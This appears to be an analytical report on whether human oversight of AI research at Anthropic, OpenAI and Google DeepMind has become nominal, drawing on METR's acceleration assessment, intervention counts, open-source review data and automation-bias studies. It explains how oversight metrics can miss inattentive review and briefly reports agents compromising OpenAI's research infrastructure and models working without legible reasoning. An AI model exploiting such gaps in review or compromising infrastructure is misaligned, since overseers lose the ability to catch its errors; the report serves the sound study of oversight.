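Anthropic's risk reports use some of this evidence to assess whether its models are dangerous. In February 2026 the company argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating R&D. Its evidence included a small survey of its staff about using Opus 4.6. At the time, the company's threshold concerned the replacement of entry-level researchers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the survey among the non-public evidence Anthropic relied on, along with internal tests of AI research ability and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

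In May METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its case. It thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the questions poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as negative, which matters more when few people answer. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own evaluations. It would probably have disagreed based on the February evidence alone. It recommended larger and more detailed surveys, and other measures that would give earlier warning.

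METR also pointed to its own research on how badly people judge AI's effect on their work. In an experiment in early 2025, open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Nominal oversight could make such surveys even less reliable. Staff who check a model's work closely are best placed to say whether it can replace a researcher, but it is hard to separate their survey answers from those of colleagues who approve the work unread.

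According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 report that it believed AI assistance had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic was less confident in this than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning that models scored too high for the tests to measure further improvement.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public wording with a private version that Anthropic showed METR. In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two, and it thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that exceeding a factor of two overall "seems plausible". METR used figures from the private report to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. Although this is below two, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers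 more, which seems right, since the uncertainty was far larger than 0.03.

### METR's estimate of the pace

On November 5, 2026, METR published two documents about Anthropic: a review of the August report and the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's news report *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives details of the second. A small METR team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute (the computing power used to train models), staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

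The access went well beyond what METR usually has in its evaluations. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, which included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. For the November assessment, it saw scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to the models themselves.

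METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model. METR could include unreleased models by using the date on which most Anthropic employees gained access. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

The 95% confidence interval for this ratio runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The ratio also depends on how the index spreads easy and hard benchmarks along a single scale, because this affects the distance between models. Under different assumptions about that spread, METR's estimates ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Brinsa notes that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

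The ratio also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offered two possible reasons. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the later rise and make 1.9 too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do, in which case comparing it with other companies makes its progress look slower than it is.

METR also drew on interviews and internal evidence. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the old rate, though a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. A program or a marking scheme can check the answers to such tasks. Choosing a research question and deciding whether to trust a result are much harder to score, and people seem to contribute most to that work. A doubling on the index is therefore weak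 evidence about how well Claude could do research without people.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If progress ran at twice the old pace, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old pace. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025, and one researcher named hiring as probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed.

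The timing supports METR's caution. The faster trend began around October 2025, but Claude still led less than 1% of Anthropic's R&D work in February 2026. The later growth in Claude's share can't have caused an acceleration that started months earlier. AI could still have helped from the start at lower levels of the automation scale, by writing code under close direction.

The interviews suggest how this help speeds up research. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they tried far more with AI. In this account, the ideas still come from people. METR found that AI mostly assists researchers and can't yet make a highly significant contribution to the most important parts of model training without their help. Researchers described "signs of life", early indications that such contributions could come soon.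 Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

This finding counts against the idea that Anthropic's researchers had become a formality by October 2026. If AI couldn't make the most important contributions on its own, then replacing every person with automatic approval would probably have changed the results. But METR assessed what AI could do, not how carefully people supervised it. Some teams could still have been approving work without reading it, particularly on the less important parts.

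### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, METR could not publicly describe key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, or details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

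That reason is plausible, since a competitor could learn from a list of what had made research faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who is responsible for its scaling policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. METR said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". The redacted details of bottlenecks may be the greatest loss for anyone interested in what people still contribute, because they could have shown whether research at Anthropic is mostly held up by a lack of computing power, a lack of new ideas or the need for somebody's approval.

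Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities. METR disclosed two pressures on its independence. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

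### Whether July's models had crossed the threshold

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models it had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which concerns a doubling in the pace of AI progress. The indicator at 1.97 and the admission in the private report support this view, as does METR's estimate of about two, although that estimate is for October, not July.

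Automation only has to be plausibly a large part of the cause, so a doubling of the pace of progress would qualify if AI accounted for 80% of the increase. A threshold that required AI alone to double the pace would not yet be met, because AI's contribution would raise the pace to only about 1.8 times the old rate.

The choice of baseline could make METR's ratio too small or too large. Anthropic compares present progress with the time before AI contributed much, whereas METR's baseline runs to October 2025, eight months after the first release of Claude Code. If AI was already speeding up research in those months, the increase over a period without AI would be larger than METR's ratio. But METR also noted that Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the ratio too large.

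The estimated speedup could reasonably be 1.3 or 3, so nobody can say exactly when the pace of progress doubled. The threshold can also be crossed while risk is still low, because it is meant as an early warning. Anthropic declared in November that it had met the threshold, but it relied on expected future models, so the declaration did not settle whether July's models had already met it.

### How staff can be 12 times faster and progress only twice as fast

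Anthropic's employees estimate much larger gains from AI in their own work than METR estimates for the company. In a March 2026 survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. In informal Slack polls in October, staff said the most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

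Even if people judge their own speed correctly, working faster doesn't translate directly into progress. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has calculated what the eightfold rise in merged code would imply under a standard economic model, though others at METR disagree with his assumptions. The model assumes that research needs both code and everything else a researcher does, such as thinking and writing. If coding used to take a share *β* of researchers' time, and they now produce *M* times as much code while the rest stays the same, their total output rises by a factor of *M* to the power *β*. With *M* = 8 and *β* = 0.5, that is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

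When Kwa widely varied the assumption about how easily code can substitute for other research work, the result stayed within about 3% of 2.8. The quality of the code matters more. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the range falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. If AI also uses 1.8 times as many lines for the same function, as METR's experiment with open-source developers roughly suggested, the gain is only about twofold.

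The pace of progress depends on computing power as well as on how fast researchers work. Kwa uses a rule from Ryan Greenblatt in which the overall speed-up is the labour speed-up to the power 0.55, multiplied by the factor by which computing power changes to the power 0.45. The table applies this rule to each of the figures, with computing power held constant.

| Evidence | How much faster researchers work | Implied pace of progress |
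|---|---|---|
| Eight times as much code, second quarter of 2026 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Staff survey, March 2026 | 4 | 2.1 |
| Slack polls, October 2026 | 12 | 3.9 |
| Working back from METR's estimate, October 2026 | 3.5 | 2 |

The Slack polls imply a pace of progress above even the threefold increase that would not have surprised METR, so probably either staff were overestimating their speed or much of what they produced added little to progress. The March survey implies that the pace had already doubled, but Anthropic said in April that the speedup due to AI was "well short of" a doubling.

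Anthropic argued that doubling the pace of progress through faster staff would take a productivity gain of roughly 40-fold, about ten times what it had observed. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, rejects this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* and guesses that labour about five times as fast would be enough. It expects that labour 40 times as fast would much more than double the pace. By Greenblatt's rule, the pace would rise more than sevenfold.

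### Doubled progress with people still contributing

In the same model, progress can double without people doing any less of the thinking. Doubling it requires researchers to become about 3.5 times as productive, which they could do by producing about 12 times as much code if coding used to take half their time. Kwa's calculation holds the rest of their output constant, so they could choose as many questions, interpret as many results and reject as many bad ideas as before AI. Anthropic would then cross its threshold for the pace of progress while its researchers still did all their earlier work except writing code.

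That makes a twofold pace poor evidence that human oversight has become nominal, though it is not a flaw in the threshold if the concern is that progress leaves too little time for safety research or for governments to respond. METR's findings roughly fit this pattern, with progress at about twice the old rate and AI mostly assisting people who still make the most important contributions.

Readers also could not tell from the delegation share whether those people had stopped paying attention. Suppose the researchers responsible for the 26% of work that Claude leads began approving all of it without reading it. Claude would complete the same tasks from the same high-level requests, so its share would probably stay at 26%. The pace of progress might rise for a while, because human review is one of the bottlenecks. A wrong conclusion approved this way would reduce the pace only if it lowered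 the next model's benchmark scores.

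## OpenAI and Google DeepMind: counting how often people step in

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published figures on how often people step in while AI works. These should be better evidence of the role people play than Anthropic's figures on delegation. At OpenAI, more than half of the successful tasks in one group involved at least one intervention. At Google DeepMind, about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Both figures suggest that people were still needed, but the strength of this evidence depends on what each company counted.

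### OpenAI's research intern and its 3.1 workdays

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a goal it had set the previous autumn. OpenAI uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and work with less supervision.

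The technology site Gear Live (2026) points out that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and graded itself. The bigger problem for oversight is the phrase "under human direction", because a system can meet the definition even if the person in charge contributes nothing after the first request. OpenAI could have announced the same milestone whether its researchers corrected the intern every hour or approved its work without reading it.

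By mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Until June, agents had logged fewer workdays than humans. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so Kahn overstates the figure by calling it three days of "research output". Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, also questions whether it amounts to three extra researchers. 3.1 agent-workdays is 24.8 hours, so one agent per researcher, running around the clock, would nearly produce the figure.

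Running time limits how closely people can watch. A researcher who spent all day watching agents would have about 19 minutes for each hour that an agent ran. Heavy users would have far less. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Agents also start other agents, and OpenAI includes these in its count of how many a researcher runs at once. The researcher may not know what some of them are doing.

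### How OpenAI counted interventions

OpenAI used an agentic classifier, an AI agent that sorts records of past work sessions, to judge whether tasks had succeeded. The classifier apparently worked from a random 2% of conversations between January and July. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long they would probably have taken a person. In the four-to-eight-hour group, more than half of the successes involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI concluded that agents still need significant human steering, especially on complex tasks.

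OpenAI analysed only tasks with a ground truth outcome, meaning that the classifier could determine whether the task had succeeded. Its graph of success rates over time also leaves out points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. The data cover most, but not all, agent use. "Researcher" means anyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

Requiring a known outcome makes these success rates more trustworthy than Anthropic's, which can rise when users stop checking. But it also excludes much of the work in which human judgement matters most, so OpenAI's figure mostly describes work that is easy to check. A session about a new data filter, for example, would probably be labelled uncertain and left out.

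The figure is the share of successful tasks with an intervention, so it also leaves out failures. It doesn't count a session in which an agent misread the request, nobody noticed, and the task failed. Inattention would do the most visible damage in such sessions.

Another problem with counting tasks with "one or more" interventions is that long tasks give people more chances to step in. Suppose the chance of an intervention is *p* for each hour of work, where hours are the time a person would have needed. The chance of at least one intervention in a task of *t* hours is then 1 − (1 − *p*)^*t*. If *p* is 12%, a one-hour task has a 12% chance and a six-hour task has a 54% chance. A constant rate of about one intervention per eight hours would therefore be enough to produce OpenAI's result, even if harder tasks needed no more steering per hour than easy ones. The number of interventions per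 hour would show whether more complex tasks need more steering.

OpenAI says people still set its research priorities. Session records are a poor way to check this, because people make many of those decisions in meetings. Events in the summer provide better evidence. After agents compromised its research infrastructure in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

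On August 7, OpenAI added restrictions on its new model Astra because of early signs that the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning work OpenAI analysed fell by a further 59.2%. Researchers moved much of that computing power to other models, offsetting about 85% of the drop. A count of interventions inside tasks would miss these large human decisions. But a security breach and a warning about hacking prompted them, so they provide little evidence of how often people reject an ordinary experiment.

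Some human interventions may also disappear because agents now do the work that led to them. Between January and August, OpenAI's researchers greatly increased their use of agents for technical help and for monitoring training runs. An agent that notices and repairs a crash saves a person from stepping in, without making anyone less attentive. Fewer people came to several teams' troubleshooting office hours, and one team stopped holding them. Records of agent use can't show what colleagues would have noticed while helping, as with the small favours that an Anthropic employee missed.

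### What two OpenAI researchers wrote

Daniel Selsam, the OpenAI researcher who barely looks at raw code anymore, wrote more broadly in his *Personal Statement on AI Risk* (2026) that "human researchers are losing the ability and the will to take true ownership" of research driven by models. He said researchers and engineers throughout the work increasingly depend on models "even to perceive the world". Bodkin and colleagues quote Selsam's statement alongside the remark by his pseudonymous colleague roon about having one copy of a model read another copy's output. Roon called the change relatively recent and thought people were still reading the code "1-1.5 generations ago".

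These statements come from two people, one of them anonymous to most readers, and don't show how many of their colleagues work the same way. Selsam was writing about AI risk, so he had a reason to mention what worried him. He also knows his own habits better than the abilities of everyone around him. Still, both describe work they see firsthand, and their accounts are specific enough to take seriously.

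Their accounts are also compatible with OpenAI's figure. A researcher who never opens the code can still step in five times during a task, each time because a number in the summary looks wrong, and the classifier could record all five interventions. But a researcher who knows the experiment only through the model's description can correct only the problems that appear in that description.

Selsam mentions both ability and will, and losing one calls for a different remedy than losing the other. If people have lost the will to check, a company could give them more time or hold them responsible for mistakes. Neither would help people who have lost the ability, because they could spend an hour on the code and still miss the error.

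### What Google DeepMind counted as steering

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI R&D and said that AI was automating some components while people remained involved. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), from the news site Decrypt, adds that AI wrote most of Google's production code and that the company's internal index of model capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

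*AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, gives more exact figures and explains what counted as steering. By September, AI made 91.3% of code changes inside Google DeepMind. But only 11.9% of merge requests, which are requests to add a change to the shared code, were "fully autonomous", meaning that people gave the AI fewer than three rounds of instructions. The other 88.1% counted as needing people.

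虎嗅网 describes the 88.1% as work in which researchers had to set the direction, make repeated corrections or even rewrite core parts by hand. That is surely true of some of it, but the definition is based on the number of instructions, not their content, so a request for which somebody typed "continue" three times would also be included. The 88.1% presumably also includes code that people wrote without AI. If both percentages count the same changes, such code could account for 8.7 points of the 88.1, leaving about 79% in which AI did the work with at least three rounds of instructions.

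A change can also count as "fully autonomous" when a person has stepped in after the opening request. They can send one more message if that request counts as a round, or two if it doesn't. A single message is enough to tell an agent that it has been testing a model on its own training data and must start again. The classification also depends on how people write. A change counts as autonomous if a researcher puts all the instructions on one page at the start, but as steered if they send the same page in four pieces.

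The table compares how the two companies would probably count the same behaviour, assuming OpenAI's classifier treats every message after the opening request as an intervention.

| What the person did after the opening request | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Approved the result unread | No intervention | Fully autonomous |
| Read every line of the result, then approved it | No intervention | Fully autonomous |
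| Caught a fatal flaw in one message | Intervention | Fully autonomous |
| Typed "continue" three times | Intervention | Needed a person |

Neither measure distinguishes a careful reader who finds nothing wrong from someone who never looked. Google DeepMind's measure would also rank three empty messages above a single message that saved the experiment. The companies' headline figures can't be compared, because OpenAI's covers successful tasks of a certain length and Google DeepMind's covers merge requests of any size.

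Both counts can miss work that people do before and after a run. *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon* (Weale, Yang and Biernat, 2026) describes how Google left the model alone for 11 hours to look for slow code in its open-source framework for building AI agents. People wrote the prompts and rule files beforehand. Afterwards, they reviewed the work, accepting two of the model's optimisations and rejecting four. The run cut the time needed to prepare long sessions by about 40%.

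Nobody intervened during those 11 hours, but approving every change automatically would have let through three times as many. This was a product launch demonstration, and it involved improving ordinary software rather than AI research, but it shows that people can leave an agent entirely alone while it works and still decide most of what happens to its work.

### Self-improvement as "a major factor"

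The October findings are hard to reconcile with what Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google DeepMind's chief, told the *Financial Times* in an interview published on November 29. *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement* (Faridi, 2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement a significant factor in the company's stronger competitive position. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he credited it with better models and faster releases. Google released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18.

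Faisal describes AI helping researchers design models, tune settings, generate training data and find bugs in the next generation. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that this process runs on its own, and stressed that people would continue to oversee it. His use of "recursive self-improvement" therefore seems to include much of what would count in the October report as automating some components.

AI could also have contributed a lot without changing the trend. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, progress would slow without help, and AI might only be keeping it steady. That would make a steady index consistent with Kavukcuoglu's remark, but not with the company's explanation for Argon's high score, which was computing power and investment. He may have been referring to the three later models. An executive discussing new products also has more reason to emphasise AI's role than a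 company does when it assesses whether it has crossed its own danger threshold.

Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) reports that agents already control part of the computing power used to develop the next Gemini models. If so, they do some of the work that Epoch AI's list of research tasks puts under "Decide". Giving one experiment more computing power than another doesn't necessarily change any code, so a count based on merge requests could miss it.

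### Why a low rate is hard to interpret

An intervention can be a correction that changes the conclusion of the research, a missing fact, or the word "continue". A missing fact, such as where a colleague stored a dataset, may be essential to the task, but better documentation could supply it as well as a researcher could. Typing "continue" is automatic approval. If most interventions were of this last kind, a company could have a high intervention rate even though its AI worked autonomously in practice.

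A low intervention rate is also hard to interpret, because it can mean that the AI is capable or that people are inattentive. The hypothetical teams below each give AI 100 tasks. People intervene only when they notice an error, and they always fix it.

| Team | Tasks AI gets right alone | Errors people fix | Errors left | Successful tasks with an intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker AI, attentive people | 40 | 45 | 15 | 53% |
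| Weaker AI, inattentive people | 40 | 10 | 50 | 20% |
| Stronger AI, attentive people | 80 | 18 | 2 | 18% |

The inattentive people with the weaker AI have almost the same intervention rate as the attentive people with the stronger AI, but they leave 25 times as many errors. A company that knew how every task had turned out could tell the teams apart. OpenAI can partly do this because it knows the outcomes of the tasks it analysed. Success on those tasks generally rose from January to July. If interventions on them fell while success kept rising, better AI would be the likely explanation. For research without a known outcome, nobody can count the errors left.

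People can also start stepping in less often because it is convenient, before anyone has good evidence that the AI can be trusted. The Decoder, a news site about AI, reported in January that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had quickly given agents full access to his computer, despite initial doubts, because "the agent seems to really do reasonable things". He expected other people to do the same, and worried that society would "sleepwalk" into a crisis by trusting complex models without the necessary security.

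People may also step in less because they have less information for spotting mistakes. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that the company was losing its ability to rely on a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces as it works. Kahn reports that models can now complete some complex tasks without writing out any reasoning. An attentive researcher who used to catch mistakes by reading that reasoning would then intervene less often, even if the model made as many mistakes as before.

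### Data that would tell attention from neglect

The most useful data would come from tasks in which nobody intervened. A company could pick some at random and give experts enough time to read the code, rerun the analysis and look for errors. If the experts found almost none, the low intervention rate would reflect good work by the AI. If they found many that the original approver could have seen, that would point to inattention. Errors that appeared only after a rerun would suggest that even a careful approver had little chance of catching them.

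The sample would have to be fairly large. If experts checked 300 tasks and found no serious errors, the company could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 1%. With 10,000 such tasks a month, there could still be almost 100 serious errors each month.

Where people did intervene, the company could restart the agent from just before the intervention and send it "continue" instead of the person's message. If the agent reached the same result anyway, the intervention had probably made little difference. Agents don't behave identically each time, so each case would need several reruns. These would take little compute for short coding tasks, but a lot for an intervention that affected a large training run.

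Companies could collect other evidence more easily. They could record how long people kept a result open before approving it, although an open window doesn't prove that anyone read it. Written review comments, which outsiders can count in open-source projects, at least show that someone responded to the work. Bodkin and colleagues also discuss a proposal by Chan and colleagues to track how many defects escape review and how long people take to discover them, sorted by severity. A long delay in finding an obvious defect would be good evidence of neglect, but companies would get that evidence only after the defect had done its damage.

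Bodkin and colleagues note that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed a level at which such metrics would trigger limits on its work. Pachocki wrote that the core challenge of automating AI research is to keep people "a part of the continued improvement process". A minimum intervention rate might not achieve this, because researchers could meet it by typing "continue" more often. A limit on the serious errors that experts find in tasks completed without intervention would be harder to meet that way, and it would let people leave an agent alone when its work was good.

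## Open-source AI projects: more code and fewer review comments

Open-source projects publish both their code and the discussion of each change, so outsiders can count the review comments, which they can't do for work inside Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. To alter a project, a developer submits a proposed change, called a pull request on the hosting site GitHub. A second developer, the reviewer, sees which lines the change adds or removes and can attach an inline comment to any of them. The reviewer might ask why a function ignores an error, or point out that a test is missing. They then approve the change or ask for revisions. The change becomes part of the project when somebody merges it.

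A reviewer can approve a code change with one click, but usually has to read a line to comment usefully on it. So if review became nominal, approvals would continue while comments became rarer. Bodkin and colleagues, who want auditors to test what researchers understand, measured approvals and comments in 2,135 code repositories belonging to 224 organisations. They compared January to March 2024, before coding agents were common, with October 2025 to June 2026. Developers merged between 54,000 and 162,000 changes in each of these quarters. The researchers counted only reviews and comments from the first eight weeks after a change was submitted, so that older changes had no more time to collect them than recent ones.

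Among 337 people who contributed regularly throughout, the median contributor submitted about 6,300 lines of code in the first quarter of 2024 and 17,700 in the second quarter of 2026, an increase of 183%. Output roughly tripled among contributors whose work showed traces of AI tools and more than doubled among the rest.

The table shows what happened to review. High-volume accounts are the 42 that merged at least 300 changes in one of the quarters, and ordinary accounts are the rest. A change counts as reviewed if a person other than its author formally reviewed it. The last two columns are calculated from the study's monthly totals.

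| Merged changes | Reviewed | Comments per 1,000 lines | Lines per reviewed change | Comments per reviewed change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accounts, early 2024 | 77% | 4.0 | 366 | 1.5 |
| Ordinary accounts, no AI detected, June 2026 | 79% | 1.8 | 603 | 1.1 |
| Ordinary accounts, AI detected, June 2026 | 71% | 1.4 | 772 | 1.1 |
| High-volume accounts, early 2024 | 49% | 1.8 | 228 | 0.4 |
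| High-volume accounts, June 2026 | 20% | 0.8 | 732 | 0.6 |

People kept reviewing most changes from ordinary accounts, but comments per thousand lines of code fell to 46% of the early 2024 rate where the researchers detected no AI, and to 36% where they did. An outside observer would see a similar pattern if oversight were nominal.

### Reading the drop in comments

Most of the drop comes from changes getting longer. If reviewers had still written 1.5 comments per change in June 2026, the rate would have fallen to about 2.4 comments per thousand lines for changes without detected AI and 1.9 for changes with it. Comments per change also fell by about a quarter, by almost the same amount in both groups.

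Whether longer changes need more comments depends on what is in them. Bodkin and colleagues counted every line, including generated files and code copied from other projects. Reviewers don't need to discuss 500 lines of generated test data, but 500 extra lines of training code can contain more mistakes, so one would expect more comments on them. The study doesn't separate these cases, so the fall in comments per thousand lines probably exaggerates the loss of attention, while the fall in comments per change may understate it.

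It is also hard to say how much of the decline is due to AI. The researchers detected AI from signatures tools leave in the code's history, from agents' accounts, and from the names some tools give their work. Some tools leave no trace by default, and a common way of merging changes erases the signatures. The 17% of changes with detected AI in the second quarter of 2026 is therefore a minimum, and the group without detected AI surely contains a lot of AI-written code. That could explain why comments fell in both groups.

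Review comments may also have declined for another reason. By October 2025, comments per thousand lines had already fallen by 28% on changes without detected AI, although the researchers could detect AI in only about 3% of that quarter's changes. They have no data for the preceding year and a half, so it is unclear whether the decline began with coding agents or before them.

In June 2026, reviewers in the typical contributor's project were about as likely to review AI-assisted changes as other changes. When Bodkin and colleagues weighted projects by their number of core contributors, the review rate was about 78% for both. Counting every change equally gives rates of 71% for AI-assisted changes and 79% for the others, but a few very busy projects have a large influence on those figures.

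The high-volume accounts are a clearer case of missing review. Their share of merged changes grew from about 5% in early 2024 to 15% in the second quarter of 2026, when they produced roughly 38% of all changes that nobody else reviewed. Largely because of them, the share of all merged changes with a human review fell from 76% to 69%. However, in projects active in every quarter of the study, the review rate for these accounts fell only from about 49% to 44%. The drop to 20% comes mostly from other projects, many of them probably new. The researchers also did not check what the accounts were submitting, and some of it may be routine updates that didn't need a second reader.

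A review without comments doesn't prove neglect. In the later period, only 20 to 26% of changes from ordinary accounts received an inline comment, and many of the others must have been small and correct. Reviewers may also have discussed a change in chat or in the review summary, neither of which the study counts. Still, comments are worth watching. Bodkin and colleagues cite earlier research on three open-source projects in which participation in review predicted the number of defects after release, and a survey in which reviewers said their main difficulty was understanding the change.

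### Why people stop checking

Bainbridge, a psychologist, described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), long before AI wrote any code. In the power stations and chemical plants she discussed, the operators' job had changed from controlling a process to watching a computer control it. Designers automated whatever they could and left people the rest, including taking over when something went wrong. Operators need the most skill at that moment, but even experienced ones may have lost it after months of watching.

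Knowledge of the process fades in the same way, because people more easily recall what they use often, and they learn strategies by trying them and seeing the result. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time depended on former manual operators, whose skills the next generation would never acquire. Software projects may be in a similar position, since today's senior reviewers learned to recognise bad code by writing and fixing it themselves.

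People lose attention much sooner than they lose skill. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Making operators write a log doesn't solve this, since "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". A code reviewer has an advantage over an operator, because the code change stays the same while the reviewer takes a break. But a reviewer who has approved 200 sound changes in a row has the same reason as an operator to expect the next one to be fine.

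If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than people, a person also can't check each decision by making it again, however hard they try. Bainbridge thought the operator could only judge whether the decisions looked acceptable, and called this "an impossible task". For people to follow the details, the computer would have to use methods they understood and work at a speed they could keep up with, even if this were less efficient.

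Later experiments measured how much an automated aid reduces checking. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes one in which 80 students flew a simple simulated aircraft and responded to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges never were. The aid failed to announce six events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other occasions, the aid made a recommendation that the gauges contradicted, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times.

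Students who had the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it, because it helped on the many events when it was right. This complicates the case against automation, since a team can become more accurate overall while getting worse at catching the aid's mistakes. Average accuracy is a poor guide if those mistakes are the serious ones.

Skitka also tested remedies that resemble common rules for code review. In a second experiment with 144 students, adding a co-pilot to watch for errors made no measurable difference. Neither did showing "Verify" with each recommendation or telling students that they must verify. Teaching them about the two kinds of mistake reduced the number of wrong recommendations they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but they missed as many unannounced events as before. If a company responds to poor review by requiring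 two approvals, both reviewers may therefore rely on the machine and on each other.

Experience gives only partial protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. They could see the image throughout, as a code reviewer can see the code. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the rate fell from 80% to 20%.

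Evidence is mixed on whether holding people accountable reduces automation bias. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) found that people who saw themselves as accountable for their accuracy or performance in a simulated cockpit were significantly less prone to it. But when Mosier, Skitka and colleagues made some professional pilots accountable as part of an experiment, it had no significant effect. Pilots in either group who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but they may already have been more careful.

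So putting someone's name on an approval may not change much unless that person already feels responsible for the work. Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots often remembered seeing confirming signals that had never appeared. Reviewers who sincerely say they checked a change may also be wrong, so interviews and surveys are weak evidence of careful review.

### What developers learn when AI writes the code

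Automation bias affects people who could find a mistake if they looked, but other reviewers may look and still miss it because they never learned how the code works. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how using AI affects learning. They recruited 52 developers, most with at least seven years of coding experience, who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. The developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half could use a chat assistant that would write the full solution on request, and half had no AI. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on the ideas they had just used.

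The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic's account of the experiment. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. Either gap is large for such a short exercise. The standardised difference (the gap between the averages divided by the spread of individual scores) was 0.74 (p = 0.010). If scores followed a bell curve, the average developer without AI would have beaten about 77% of those who had it. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

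The largest gap was on questions about debugging, the skill a reviewer needs most. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the developers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them themselves. They also watched recordings of the AI group and sorted 24 people by how they had used the assistant.

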